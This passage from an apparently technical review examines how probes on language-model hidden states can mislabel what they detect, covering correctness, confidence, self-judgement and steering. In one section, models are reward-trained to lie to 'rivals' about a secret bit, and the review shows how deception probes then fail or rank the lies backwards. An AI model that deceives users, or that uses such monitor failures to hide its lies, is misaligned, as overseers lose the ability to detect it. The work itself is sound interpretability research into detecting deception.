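| The probe detects more than the wording | A classifier trained on the question's text |
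| The probe detects uncertainty as distinct from difficulty | A separate measure of difficulty, such as other models' error rates |
| The hidden states carry information specific to the model | Another model's hidden states, compared where the two models differ |
| The probe can tell a right answer from a wrong one | Right and wrong answers to the same question |

Claims about uncertainty require a control for output confidence only if the researcher also claims that the hidden states show uncertainty that the output doesn't.

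Ashuach and colleagues used only correctness labels, but their design would also suit agreement labels. Researchers could train probes on two models' hidden states to predict the first model's semantic entropy, then compare the probes on questions where one model's answers vary and the other's don't. If the probe on the first model did better, it would be detecting something specific to that model, though this could be a tendency to repeat an answer rather than a lack of doubt.

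## Experiments in which the competing labels disagree

Ashuach and colleagues could tell apart two explanations for a probe's success by looking at questions that one model answered correctly and another did not. Researchers can do the same for any two labels by finding examples on which the labels disagree and checking which label the probe's score follows. Kazei did this for date and correctness, using obscure questions about older events. If the labels agree on every example, more data of the same kind can't settle what the probe measures.

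### Why equal labels can't identify a probe

Suppose two labels have the same value on every training example. Training looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise a total of this form:

Σ loss(w·hᵢ + b, labelᵢ) + penalty on large weights

If two labels agree on every training example, swapping one for the other leaves every term in the training loss unchanged, so training on either label gives the same probe. The training data therefore equally support calling it a probe for the first label or for the second. A held-out test can't distinguish between these interpretations if the labels also agree on the test examples. Jayabahu (2026) calls this situation "perfect aliasing" in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

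The two readings come apart on examples where the labels are opposites:

| Example | Probe score | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

For the first label, examples 2 and 4 are the positives. The positive example scores higher in only one of the four positive-negative pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25. The second label swaps the positives and negatives, which reverses the result of every pair and gives an AUROC of 0.75. Ties count as half under either label, so the two AUROCs always sum to 1.

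In the invented table of 1,000 questions, the agreement and correctness labels matched on 800 and conflicted on the other 200. If two labels match on a share p of examples, a researcher should expect to need n/(1 − p) examples to find n conflict cases. For 25 conflict cases, that is 125 examples when the labels match 80% of the time, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%.

### A bit told to an ally and reversed for a rival

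Jayabahu built a game in which two labels are equal on half the trials and opposite on the rest. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It replies with one letter, using a new code in each prompt, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code prevents a probe from succeeding just by reading which letter comes next.

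On ally trials, the true bit is the same as the answer the game prescribes, so a probe trained on those trials to read the true bit is also a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The resulting model lied to rivals on every test trial and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time. Jayabahu then trained one probe on ally trials alone and another on ally and rival trials together, in both cases with the true bit as the label. Both read the last layer at the position where the model predicts its answer. These are their AUROCs for the true bit on about 150 held-out rival trials per run, along with results for other models:

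| Model | Lies to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to lie in the prompt | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives every rival the same bit | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
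| Mistral-7B, gives every rival the same bit | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the ally-trained probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. The probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the bit from the same hidden states, so the model had not hidden or erased it. Someone who treated the ally-trained probe as a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the reward had taught the model to do so. Scored as a probe for the prescribed answer, the ally-trained probe has an AUROC of 0.994.

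Reversing the sign of the ally-trained probe would also rank rival trials well, but it would then fail on ally trials. The mixed probe had to fit both. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "speaker's role" can reproduce that rule. The hidden states must therefore contain more than those two facts. But Jayabahu didn't keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so the results don't directly confirm that it works for both roles.

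The bottom two rows show that equal labels do not determine which label a probe follows. The models in these rows learned to give all rivals the same value, which was false about half the time by chance. Their ally-trained probes still mostly followed the true bit. One of these models started from the same Llama model as the one in the second row but was trained with different reinforcement learning settings.

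Results also depend on the layer probed. In one Gemma run, the ally-trained probe recovered the true bit well in the middle of the network, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.000 by layer 29. Perhaps the later layers mainly represent the answer the model is about to give. This experiment can't show whether the probe tracks the answer the game prescribes or the one the model gives, because the two were the same on every rival trial.

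### How far the ally-and-rival result goes

The mixed probe was trained on about 700 examples and the ally-trained probe on about 350. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels rather than from the extra examples. More ally trials could not have separated the labels, though, because the labels agree on every ally trial. Mixed training also requires examples of deception with known answers, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

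A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may only be decoding a copy the model kept from the prompt. That would be little evidence of how models represent facts they have to work out. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to infer the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. A mixed probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed near chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, while it could decode a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was decoding a result the model had computed.

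But this model had only been told to lie, not trained to, and it played the game poorly, lying to rivals on 55% of trials and answering allies correctly on 73%. Three attempts to train a model by reward on the inferred bit failed. The study's clearest result, that a model can lie reliably while still representing the truth internally, therefore applies only to a fact stated in the prompt.

The queue task produced a second case of equal labels. When the rule was always "more than", the bit was 1 exactly when the first queue was longer. From layer 8 onwards, a probe trained on those trials scored 1.000 on new trials with the same rule. When Jayabahu reversed the rule, the probe's AUROC at layers 16 and 20 was exactly 0. The probe had learned which queue was longer, and no test under the original rule could have shown this.

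Many deception probes learn a label that only partly matches lying. Researchers give a model an honest or a dishonest instruction and train the probe to tell which one it received. If they use both instructions equally often, on trials where the dishonest one asks for a lie, the instruction label matches actual lying at the rate

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the dishonest one]

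In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of these trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the dishonest one, so the instruction and behaviour labels matched on ½ × (0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5% of them. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time under one standard wording, which left no trials where the labels disagreed.

With more varied wordings, Gemma sometimes told the truth despite an instruction to be dishonest. Jayabahu trained probes on the instruction label and tested whether they could distinguish these truthful answers from lies. The AUROC was 0.607 with one wording left out of training and 0.080 with another left out. Such a probe can detect the instruction well and still score lies either higher or lower than truthful answers.

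### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare a model under several prompts usually train a new probe for each prompt. If the results differ, the model's hidden states may have changed, or training may have settled on a different direction. To distinguish these explanations, Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials from one version, froze it, and applied it to the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also trained a new probe for each of the 14.

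On rival trials, the frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000, while the new probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The new probes' scores alone would suggest that some prompts reversed the model's representation of the truth. The gap was largest on one prompt, where the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both probes classified that prompt's held-out ally trials perfectly, so both would have passed the usual check on held-out data.

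The variation in the new probes' AUROCs also had little to do with how often the model lied. Under two of the prompts, it lied to rivals on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the new probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Across all 12 pairs of prompts with similar lying rates, the new probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs for which it had both scores.

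A frozen probe can miss information that a new probe would find. When Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the stated-bit task to the inferred-bit task, its AUROC fell to 0.282 on one model, although new probes reached 1.000. The frozen probe tests whether one direction keeps its meaning, while the new probe tests whether any such direction can be found. Reporting both makes it harder to mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

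### Correctness crossed with self-judgement

Probes trained on correctness have a similar problem. A model usually endorses its correct answers more often than its wrong ones, so a probe that detects the model's own verdict will also predict correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by sorting answers into four cells:

| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
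|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | A | B |
| **Wrong** | C | D |

If a model answers "197" when asked for 14 × 14 and then says the answer is correct, that case belongs in cell C. Cells B and C contain the conflict cases, so a score that follows correctness should rank B above C, and one that follows self-judgement should do the reverse.

Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times. If it gave both correct and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of each answer, before the question about belief, so neither that question nor the model's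 reply could affect them.

The directions in this study are differences between average hidden states. If A, B, C and D stand for the averages of the four cells, then

W_self = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

W_correct = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

W_self is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers, computed separately for correct and wrong answers and then averaged. W_correct is the difference between correct and wrong answers, averaged in the same way over endorsed and rejected answers. The usual contrast between confident successes and recognised failures, A − D, is the sum of the two, so it mixes the effects of self-judgement and correctness.

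Lu also computed a direction without any self-judgement labels, by subtracting the average for all wrong answers from the average for all correct ones. This is how a researcher might build a simple correctness probe. Lu then took each direction from one subject and applied it to the conflict cases in the other, averaging the AUROC over layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the network:

| Model | Transfer | Correctness labels only, ranking C above B | W_self, for self-judgement | W_correct, for correctness |
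|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths to films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films to maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths to films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films to maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths to films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films to maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths to films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
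| OLMo-3-7B | films to maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In all eight transfers, the direction built from correctness labels alone ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. This is partly because the labels overlap. In the film data, for example, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its correct answers and 41% of its wrong ones, so the average for correct answers also includes a larger share of endorsed answers.

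That overlap can't explain the last column, because W_correct gives all four cells equal weight and still ranked the conflict cases the wrong way round in every transfer. Changing subject isn't the whole explanation either, because W_correct also scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases on held-out questions from the same subject. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where it scored 0.693. The same model's mathematics direction scored 0.222 on films, so a direction can follow correctness in one subject and oppose it in another.

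### How a correctness direction can rank answers backwards

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the four cells have the averages in this table. The formulas then give W_self = (2, 0) and W_correct = (1, 0.6).

| Cell | Average hidden state | Score along W_correct |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct, endorsed | (1.5, 0.3) | 1.68 |
| B: correct, rejected | (−0.5, 0.3) | −0.32 |
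| C: wrong, endorsed | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.32 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−1.5, −0.3) | −1.68 |

The direction responds to correctness, but more strongly to endorsement. Correct answers score higher than wrong ones both among endorsed answers (1.68 against 0.32) and among rejected answers (−0.32 against −1.68). Being correct adds 1.36 to the score, while being endorsed adds 2.00. In the conflict cases, the endorsed wrong answers (C) therefore score higher than the rejected correct ones (B).

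Lu found this pattern in the real data by fitting a regression to the scores from all four cells. For W_correct, the coefficients ranged from 0.10 to 0.23 for correctness and from 0.35 to 0.69 for self-judgement. The correctness coefficients were all positive, so the transferred direction carried some information about correctness even where its AUROC on the conflict cases was far below 0.5.

In the example, the second number of the hidden state separates correct from wrong answers perfectly, whatever the model's verdict. W_correct misses this because it is a difference between averages, which also includes the first number, and that number varies more with endorsement. A probe trained to classify the answers could learn to ignore the first number. Lu tested only differences between averages, so the study doesn't rule out a usable signal of correctness in hidden states.

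The example may also explain why other studies found that correctness-trained probes detect errors a model keeps repeating. *Too Consistent to Detect* compared those errors with correct answers in general. If the model would have endorsed most answers in both groups, the comparison was mainly between C and A, which W_correct ranks in the right order. Lu compared C with B, which is a much harder test.

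### How much Lu's result covers

The result held when Lu tested several other explanations. W_self still scored higher than W_correct in all eight transfers whether Lu matched the conflict cases for length, adjusted for the probability of the answer, or removed differences between questions before computing the directions. When Lu randomly shuffled the training labels, the average gap between the two scores was close to zero. On two multiple-choice sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA, where Lu supplied the answers and asked the models to judge them, W_self scored between 0.544 and 0.823 and W_correct between 0.206 and 0.487.

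The last two columns of the transfer table are not fully independent, because correctness and self-judgement have opposite labels on conflict cases. A direction with an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness therefore has an AUROC of 0.833 for self-judgement. Read this way, the two columns show that both directions follow self-judgement, and that W_self usually follows it more closely.

The sample is also highly selected. Lu started with 17,856 film questions but kept only the 912 for which Qwen2.5-7B gave both a correct and a wrong answer, with confident verdicts on each. For OLMo-3-7B on mathematics, 362 of 5,549 questions remained. Conflict cases made up between 25% and 45% of the retained answers, but this is a poor guide to how common they are in ordinary use. W_self still led in most single-layer comparisons without the confidence filter. It was ahead in 228 of 280 when Lu included every judgement,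 however weak, compared with 252 with the filter.

A direction that failed on every conflict case could still have a high AUROC for correctness on ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rejected 16% of its correct film answers and endorsed 41% of its wrong ones. Suppose a score ranked the cells A, C, B, D, without overlap. It would rank a wrong answer above a correct one only when the correct answer came from B and the wrong one from C. This happens for 0.157 × 0.406 = 6.4% of pairs, so the AUROC would be 0.94. Real cells overlap, so real scores would be lower, but an average over all answers can still hide this failure.

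It is also uncertain what the models' verdicts measure. Qwen2.5-14B rejected 72% of its correct film answers, and Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 75% of its wrong mathematics answers. Lu notes that the verdict may reflect familiarity, fluency or a habit of responding as well as an assessment of the answer. A simple preference for the word "Yes" is an unlikely explanation, because W_self stayed ahead in all 16 cases when arbitrary letters replaced "Yes" and "No" in the multiple-choice tests. None of the four models has more than 14 billion parameters, and larger models may represent correctness more distinctly.

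### What a score below 0.5 means

An AUROC well below 0.5, on enough examples, means the score tends to rank negative examples above positive ones, so reversing it gives a useful predictor. Jayabahu's AUROC of 0.006 is therefore almost as informative about the true bit as 0.994 would be, for anyone who already knows the user is a rival.

A low score against the first label on conflict cases rules out the simplest claim, that the probe's output can be read as a measure of that label wherever the probe is used. It doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the property. It also doesn't prove that the probe measures the competing label, since any other feature that is the opposite of the first label on these cases would give the same result.

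The number of conflict cases also matters. In one of Lu's follow-up tests, OLMo-3-7B rejected only four correct answers. The AUROC of W_correct was 0.239, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.018 to 0.601, so chance could account for the result.

Sometimes the reversal comes from how researchers define the label. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. In one of their datasets, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and they counted a true statement as a lie because it went against what the user expected. A linear probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe that had learned only whether a statement met the user's expectation should have scored near 1, because users ordinarily expect the truth, while one that had learned only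 truth should have scored near 0, because the training labels were reversed with respect to truth. The probe had probably learned a mixture of the two, with truth having the larger share.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on each of them, so poor transfer between two datasets didn't rule out a shared direction. This evidence has the same limit as that from Jayabahu's mixed probe, because the training data included labelled examples of every kind the probe was tested on.

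### Adding "True" or "False" to each answer

In November 2026, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, proposed a labelling scheme that makes labels disagree by design. They take an answer the model has given and add the word "True" to one copy and "False" to another. The new label is 1 if the added word fits the answer's actual correctness:

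| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | 1 |
| Correct | "False" | 0 |
| Wrong | "True" | 0 |
| Wrong | "False" | 1 |

The classes are the same size and every answer now appears with both labels, so an answer's length, its style and the difficulty of its question each predict the label only at chance, as does the added word alone. A probe can beat chance only by combining the word with something about the answer.

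Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural-network probes in this way on TriviaQA, using three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They tested the probes on TriviaQA and on two unfamiliar question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. For comparison, they trained ordinary correctness probes at the end of the answer, with no added word. The table gives the AUROC of the four-class probe first and that of the ordinary probe second:

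| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six tests on unfamiliar questions, but they did worse on TriviaQA itself for Gemma and Llama. We would expect this if the ordinary probes had learned shortcuts that work only on TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, and the model may process an answer further when it reaches the word "True" or "False". Training an ordinary probe at the added word would separate the effect of the labels from that of the position, and Bhandari and colleagues list this as future work.

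For Llama and Qwen, it clearly matters where the four-class probes are applied. At the end of the answer, without an added word, the neural-network probe did not significantly beat chance on either model, though it kept an AUROC of 0.70 on Gemma. The PopQA results are further complicated because Llama asked for clarification 22% of the time when a name was ambiguous, and the automatic grading counted those replies as errors.

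The balancing also doesn't rule out one kind of shortcut. Suppose that 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe could predict 1 for a short answer with "True" or a long answer with "False", and 0 otherwise. It would be right 70% of the time using only the answer's length and the added word. A linear probe can't apply this rule to two separately represented features, but a neural network can. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It could explain why their neural networks beat linear probes on TriviaQA. The best linear probes still reached 0.61 to 0.71 there, though, so the hidden states probably contain some direct signal of whether the word fits.

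Even that signal may be the model's own judgement. When a model judges a wrong answer to be correct, the added word "True" should match its judgement, although the label for that example is 0. A probe that detected only whether the added word matched the model's judgement would be right whenever that judgement was right. In Lu's film data, Qwen2.5-7B judged 72% of the retained answers correctly, so such a probe would have an AUROC of 0.72 on four-class labels. That is within the range of 0.69 to 0.76 for TriviaQA in the table, though the models and questions differ.

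The scheme therefore controls for features of the answer that predict correctness on their own, but it doesn't separate correctness from self-judgement. Adding "True" and "False" to a wrong answer that the model judges correct creates two more examples on which the labels conflict, but doesn't change how common such answers are. Bhandari and colleagues did not collect the models' judgements. If they did, they could score the existing probes on cells B and C alone.

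### Correctness crossed with confidence

For an agreement-trained probe, the conflict cases are errors that the model repeats and correct answers that it gives inconsistently. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used a similar division. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities for the four options. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the rest.

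They then broke the hidden states down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified features linked to uncertainty by comparing uncertain with confident answers among the correct ones, and features linked to error by comparing wrong with correct answers among the confident ones. In Llama, 700 features were more active with uncertainty only, 255 with error only, and 102 with both.

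These categories depend heavily on the entropy cut-off. When Patel and colleagues divided the questions at the median entropy instead, only 39% of Llama's uncertainty-only features and 7.5% of its error-only features stayed in their category. Most of the error-only features moved to the group linked to both, which grew to 4.6 times its original size. The evidence is therefore stronger for features that respond to both uncertainty and error than for features that respond to only one. Shared features could help an agreement-trained probe predict errors without an answer key.

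They would help least with confident errors, because to detect those the probe would need features that distinguish wrong from correct answers when entropy is low. Those features exist in this data but are weak. No error-only feature differed between the groups by as much as 0.8 standard deviations, while some uncertainty features differed by more than six, partly because the comparison used the extremes of entropy.

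## Interventions on the directions that probes find

Patel and colleagues identified features that are more active when a model is wrong, but that doesn't show the model uses them. Probes have the same limitation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on hidden states that have no causal connection to the output. To test for a connection, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

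### Steering

The usual method is steering. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. The model computes its remaining layers from h′, and the researcher compares the result with an unsteered run. Many studies use a mean difference for v, which is the difference between two average hidden states like those Lu computed.

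If v is the probe's own weight vector w, adding αv to the activation h with a positive α always raises the probe's score at that layer. For w = v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2, the score rises by α(w·v) = 2 × (0.36 + 0.64) = 2, whatever h was. Because the arithmetic guarantees this rise, evidence that the model uses the direction has to come from its output. If the model's stated confidence rises when α is positive and falls when α is negative, its output depends on that direction, at least at that layer and for pushes of that size.

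Prediction can't show this dependence, which is why *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls reading and steering together a stricter test than either alone. But steering doesn't show that the direction carries only the named construct. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes a "control handle" on behaviour from a variable that the model itself uses to represent a concept. A steering vector may mix several concepts, and a different vector may work equally well. Steering can also create artificial states. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a proof that steered hidden states fall outside the set that prompts can produce.

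If a researcher shifts a model's activations along the direction of a probe trained on agreement between the model's answers, and the answers start to vary more, the shift may have made the model less certain, or it may have flattened all the model's word probabilities, as a higher sampling temperature would. To tell these apart, the researcher would need to check other behaviour, such as whether the model also states lower confidence and declines more questions.

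### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) combined probes with steering in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. One probe used hidden states from a prompt that asked only for an answer, and predicted the model's accuracy on the question, measured as the share of 50 sampled answers that were correct. The other probe predicted the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the model stated when a different prompt told it to rate its chances without solving the problem.

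In the base version of Qwen, the probes accounted for up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on test questions (R² of 0.55 and 0.85). The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer, so the vectors were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar concluded that the model probably represents how likely it is to be correct and how confident it says it is in separate subspaces.

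For steering, they built a different vector. They gave each question with 11 versions of the confidence prompt, from one telling the model to assume it was likely to be wrong to one telling it not to underestimate itself. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state when the model stated less than 25% confidence from the average when it stated more than 75%. They then averaged these differences over questions and added a multiple of the result while the model stated its confidence. These are the average stated confidences on TriviaQA, in per cent:

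| Steering strength | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 34.5 | 17.8 | 45.5 |
| −0.50 | 38.4 | 26.8 | 53.0 |
| −0.25 | 42.8 | 30.6 | 55.5 |
| 0 (unsteered) | 56.2 | 48.1 | 60.6 |
| 0.25 | 67.1 | 56.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.50 | 83.1 | 71.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.75 | 94.5 | 87.7 | 67.8 |

Stated confidence moved roughly in proportion to the strength of the push, though much less in Qwen. It rose when the push went one way and fell when the push was reversed, which general damage to the model wouldn't explain. A vector built only from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on three other question sets. These results are good evidence that stated confidence in these models depends on the direction.

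It is less clear what the direction represents. The high- and low-confidence states for each question came from different instructions, so the direction also reflects the difference between telling a model to be bold and telling it to be cautious, although Miao and Ungar argue that comparing hidden states within a question controls for prompt framing as well as difficulty. Steering may therefore work partly by reproducing the effect of an instruction. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply, stronger steering also made its answers less accurate.

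Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the model on each question, so that its stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. This cut the calibration error on mathematics problems from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is a failure to read out knowledge the model already has. But the probe learned from accuracy labels, and an equally accurate estimate based on general question difficulty would have improved calibration just as much. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the accuracy direction, because they did not steer along it.

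### Right angles and correlated scores

Two probes at right angles can still give strongly correlated scores. The cosine depends only on the weights, while the correlation also depends on how the hidden states vary:

cosine = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.8. If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), each probe's score is one of the numbers, so the scores correlate at 0.8 even though the cosine between w₁ and w₂ is 0. If w₂ is (−0.8, 1) instead, the cosine is −0.62 but the scores are uncorrelated.

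Chance would also produce a cosine near 0. For random vectors with 4,096 entries, about 95% of cosines lie within 0.03 of zero. Two probes for the same construct could have a cosine nearly this small if most of their weights reflected noise in dimensions where the hidden states hardly vary.

Ying and colleagues found evidence of this problem in Llama-3.3-70B. Its hidden states have 8,192 entries, but in the study's data they varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The researchers tried two predictors of how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data, equivalent to the correlation formula above, had an R² of 0.98. The ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56, and only 0.01 in one condition.

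Other researchers have drawn strong conclusions from ordinary cosines. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for six metacognitive properties in five models. The cosines between the probes' directions averaged less than 0.06 in absolute value in every model, and the study took this as confirmation that the properties are "structurally independent". Yet a single direction accounted for 68–97% of the variance in the raw mean differences, which the study attributes to a shared signal indicating that the prompt has changed. Comparing the probes' scores on the same prompts would show whether they still respond to that signal.

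Because two single directions can miss shared structure, Miao and Ungar ran further tests with several directions for each property. The tests that only measured angles can't address the counterexample, but a canonical correlation analysis can, because it finds the combinations of directions in each set whose scores correlate most strongly. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. Each set of directions also explained little of the other property. The two kinds of score seem to be weakly related in these data, which supports Miao and Ungar's conclusion much better than the cosine does.

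The original comparison still has a problem because the accuracy and confidence probes were trained on different prompts. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, both the trait and the method changed, so a weak relation between the probes could come from either. Miao and Ungar also compared mean differences for accuracy and confidence within a single prompt, and those directions were not always at right angles. Their cosine reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence and −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem.

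They attribute the negative value to reasoning that disrupts the confidence signal. But they report taking the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the wording of the task may be enough to change the relation.

### Separating stated confidence from token probability

In June 2026, Kumaran tested a more specific claim by steering along the part of a stated-confidence direction that doesn't overlap with a token-probability direction. The experiment used Gemma 4 31B and the same two-step task, in which the model rates its confidence in an answer and later decides whether to give or withhold it.

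Probes on the token just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with one of 0.66. At the last token of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared only after the answer, so the question's difficulty can't fully explain it.

Kumaran built one steering vector from the 100 trials with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and another in the same way from token probabilities. Their cosine was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the layers of interest. To remove the overlap, Kumaran used this formula:

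remainder = v − (v·u)u

Here v is the stated-confidence vector and u is the token-probability vector scaled to length 1. If v also has length 1 and the cosine between v and u is 0.4, removing v's component along u leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92, at right angles to u. Kumaran also made the opposite remainder and added each one at the last token of the prompt for the later decision.

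On 200 trials that Kumaran had not used to build the vectors, pushing the stated-confidence remainder towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already withheld few answers. Pushing the token-probability remainder also changed whether the model withheld an answer.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit more than it reflects correctness. The steering results support part of this conclusion, since a direction taken from stated confidence still affected the decision after the geometric overlap was removed. But scores along what remained of the direction could still correlate with token probability, for the reason the two-number example shows.

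The evidence comparing stated confidence with correctness comes from the prediction results, which Kumaran extended to four reasoning models. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness did, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. The steering experiment couldn't test correctness because the model had already given its answer. It also didn't show that the two remainders do different things, since both affected whether the model withheld an answer. Separating them more clearly would require a second outcome that only one of them changes.

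Kumaran ran this steering experiment in only one model. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine between the two steering vectors was about 0.80, so removing their overlap would have left each vector with only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of its original length. Kumaran judged that these shortened vectors would be too hard to interpret and did not run the experiment in that model.

### Suppressing groups of features

Patel and colleagues intervened on features instead of whole directions. Their sparse autoencoders list 32,768 features for each of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, and rebuild the state by adding up a fixed vector for each active feature. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to zero and added the resulting change to the original hidden state. If feature i has activity zᵢ and vector dᵢ, this amounts to

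h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

Suppression is therefore steering with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is.

The researchers suppressed features from the groups linked to uncertainty only, to error only and to both. Before suppressing several together, they screened them on half of the MMLU questions and kept only those that individually lowered the entropy of the model's answer without lowering its accuracy. For Llama, the results were:

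| Features | Number suppressed | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | one at a time | up to −10.2 points | not compared here |
| Uncertainty only, screened | 63 together | minimal | −0.38 |
| Error only | one at a time, 137 tested | −0.03 points on average | +0.001 on average |
| Mixed, screened | 55 together | +1.10 points | −0.62 |
| Random, screened | matched to the mixed group | +0.05 points | −0.006 |

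Patel and colleagues call the uncertainty features essential, the error features inert and the mixed features harmful. The random control makes it unlikely that suppressing an arbitrary set of features would have the same effect as suppressing the mixed ones. But the effect depends heavily on how the mixed features are screened. When the researchers selected them only for lowering entropy, 86 passed instead of 55, and suppressing them together cut accuracy by 10.78 points, so the mixed group includes features that accuracy depends on.

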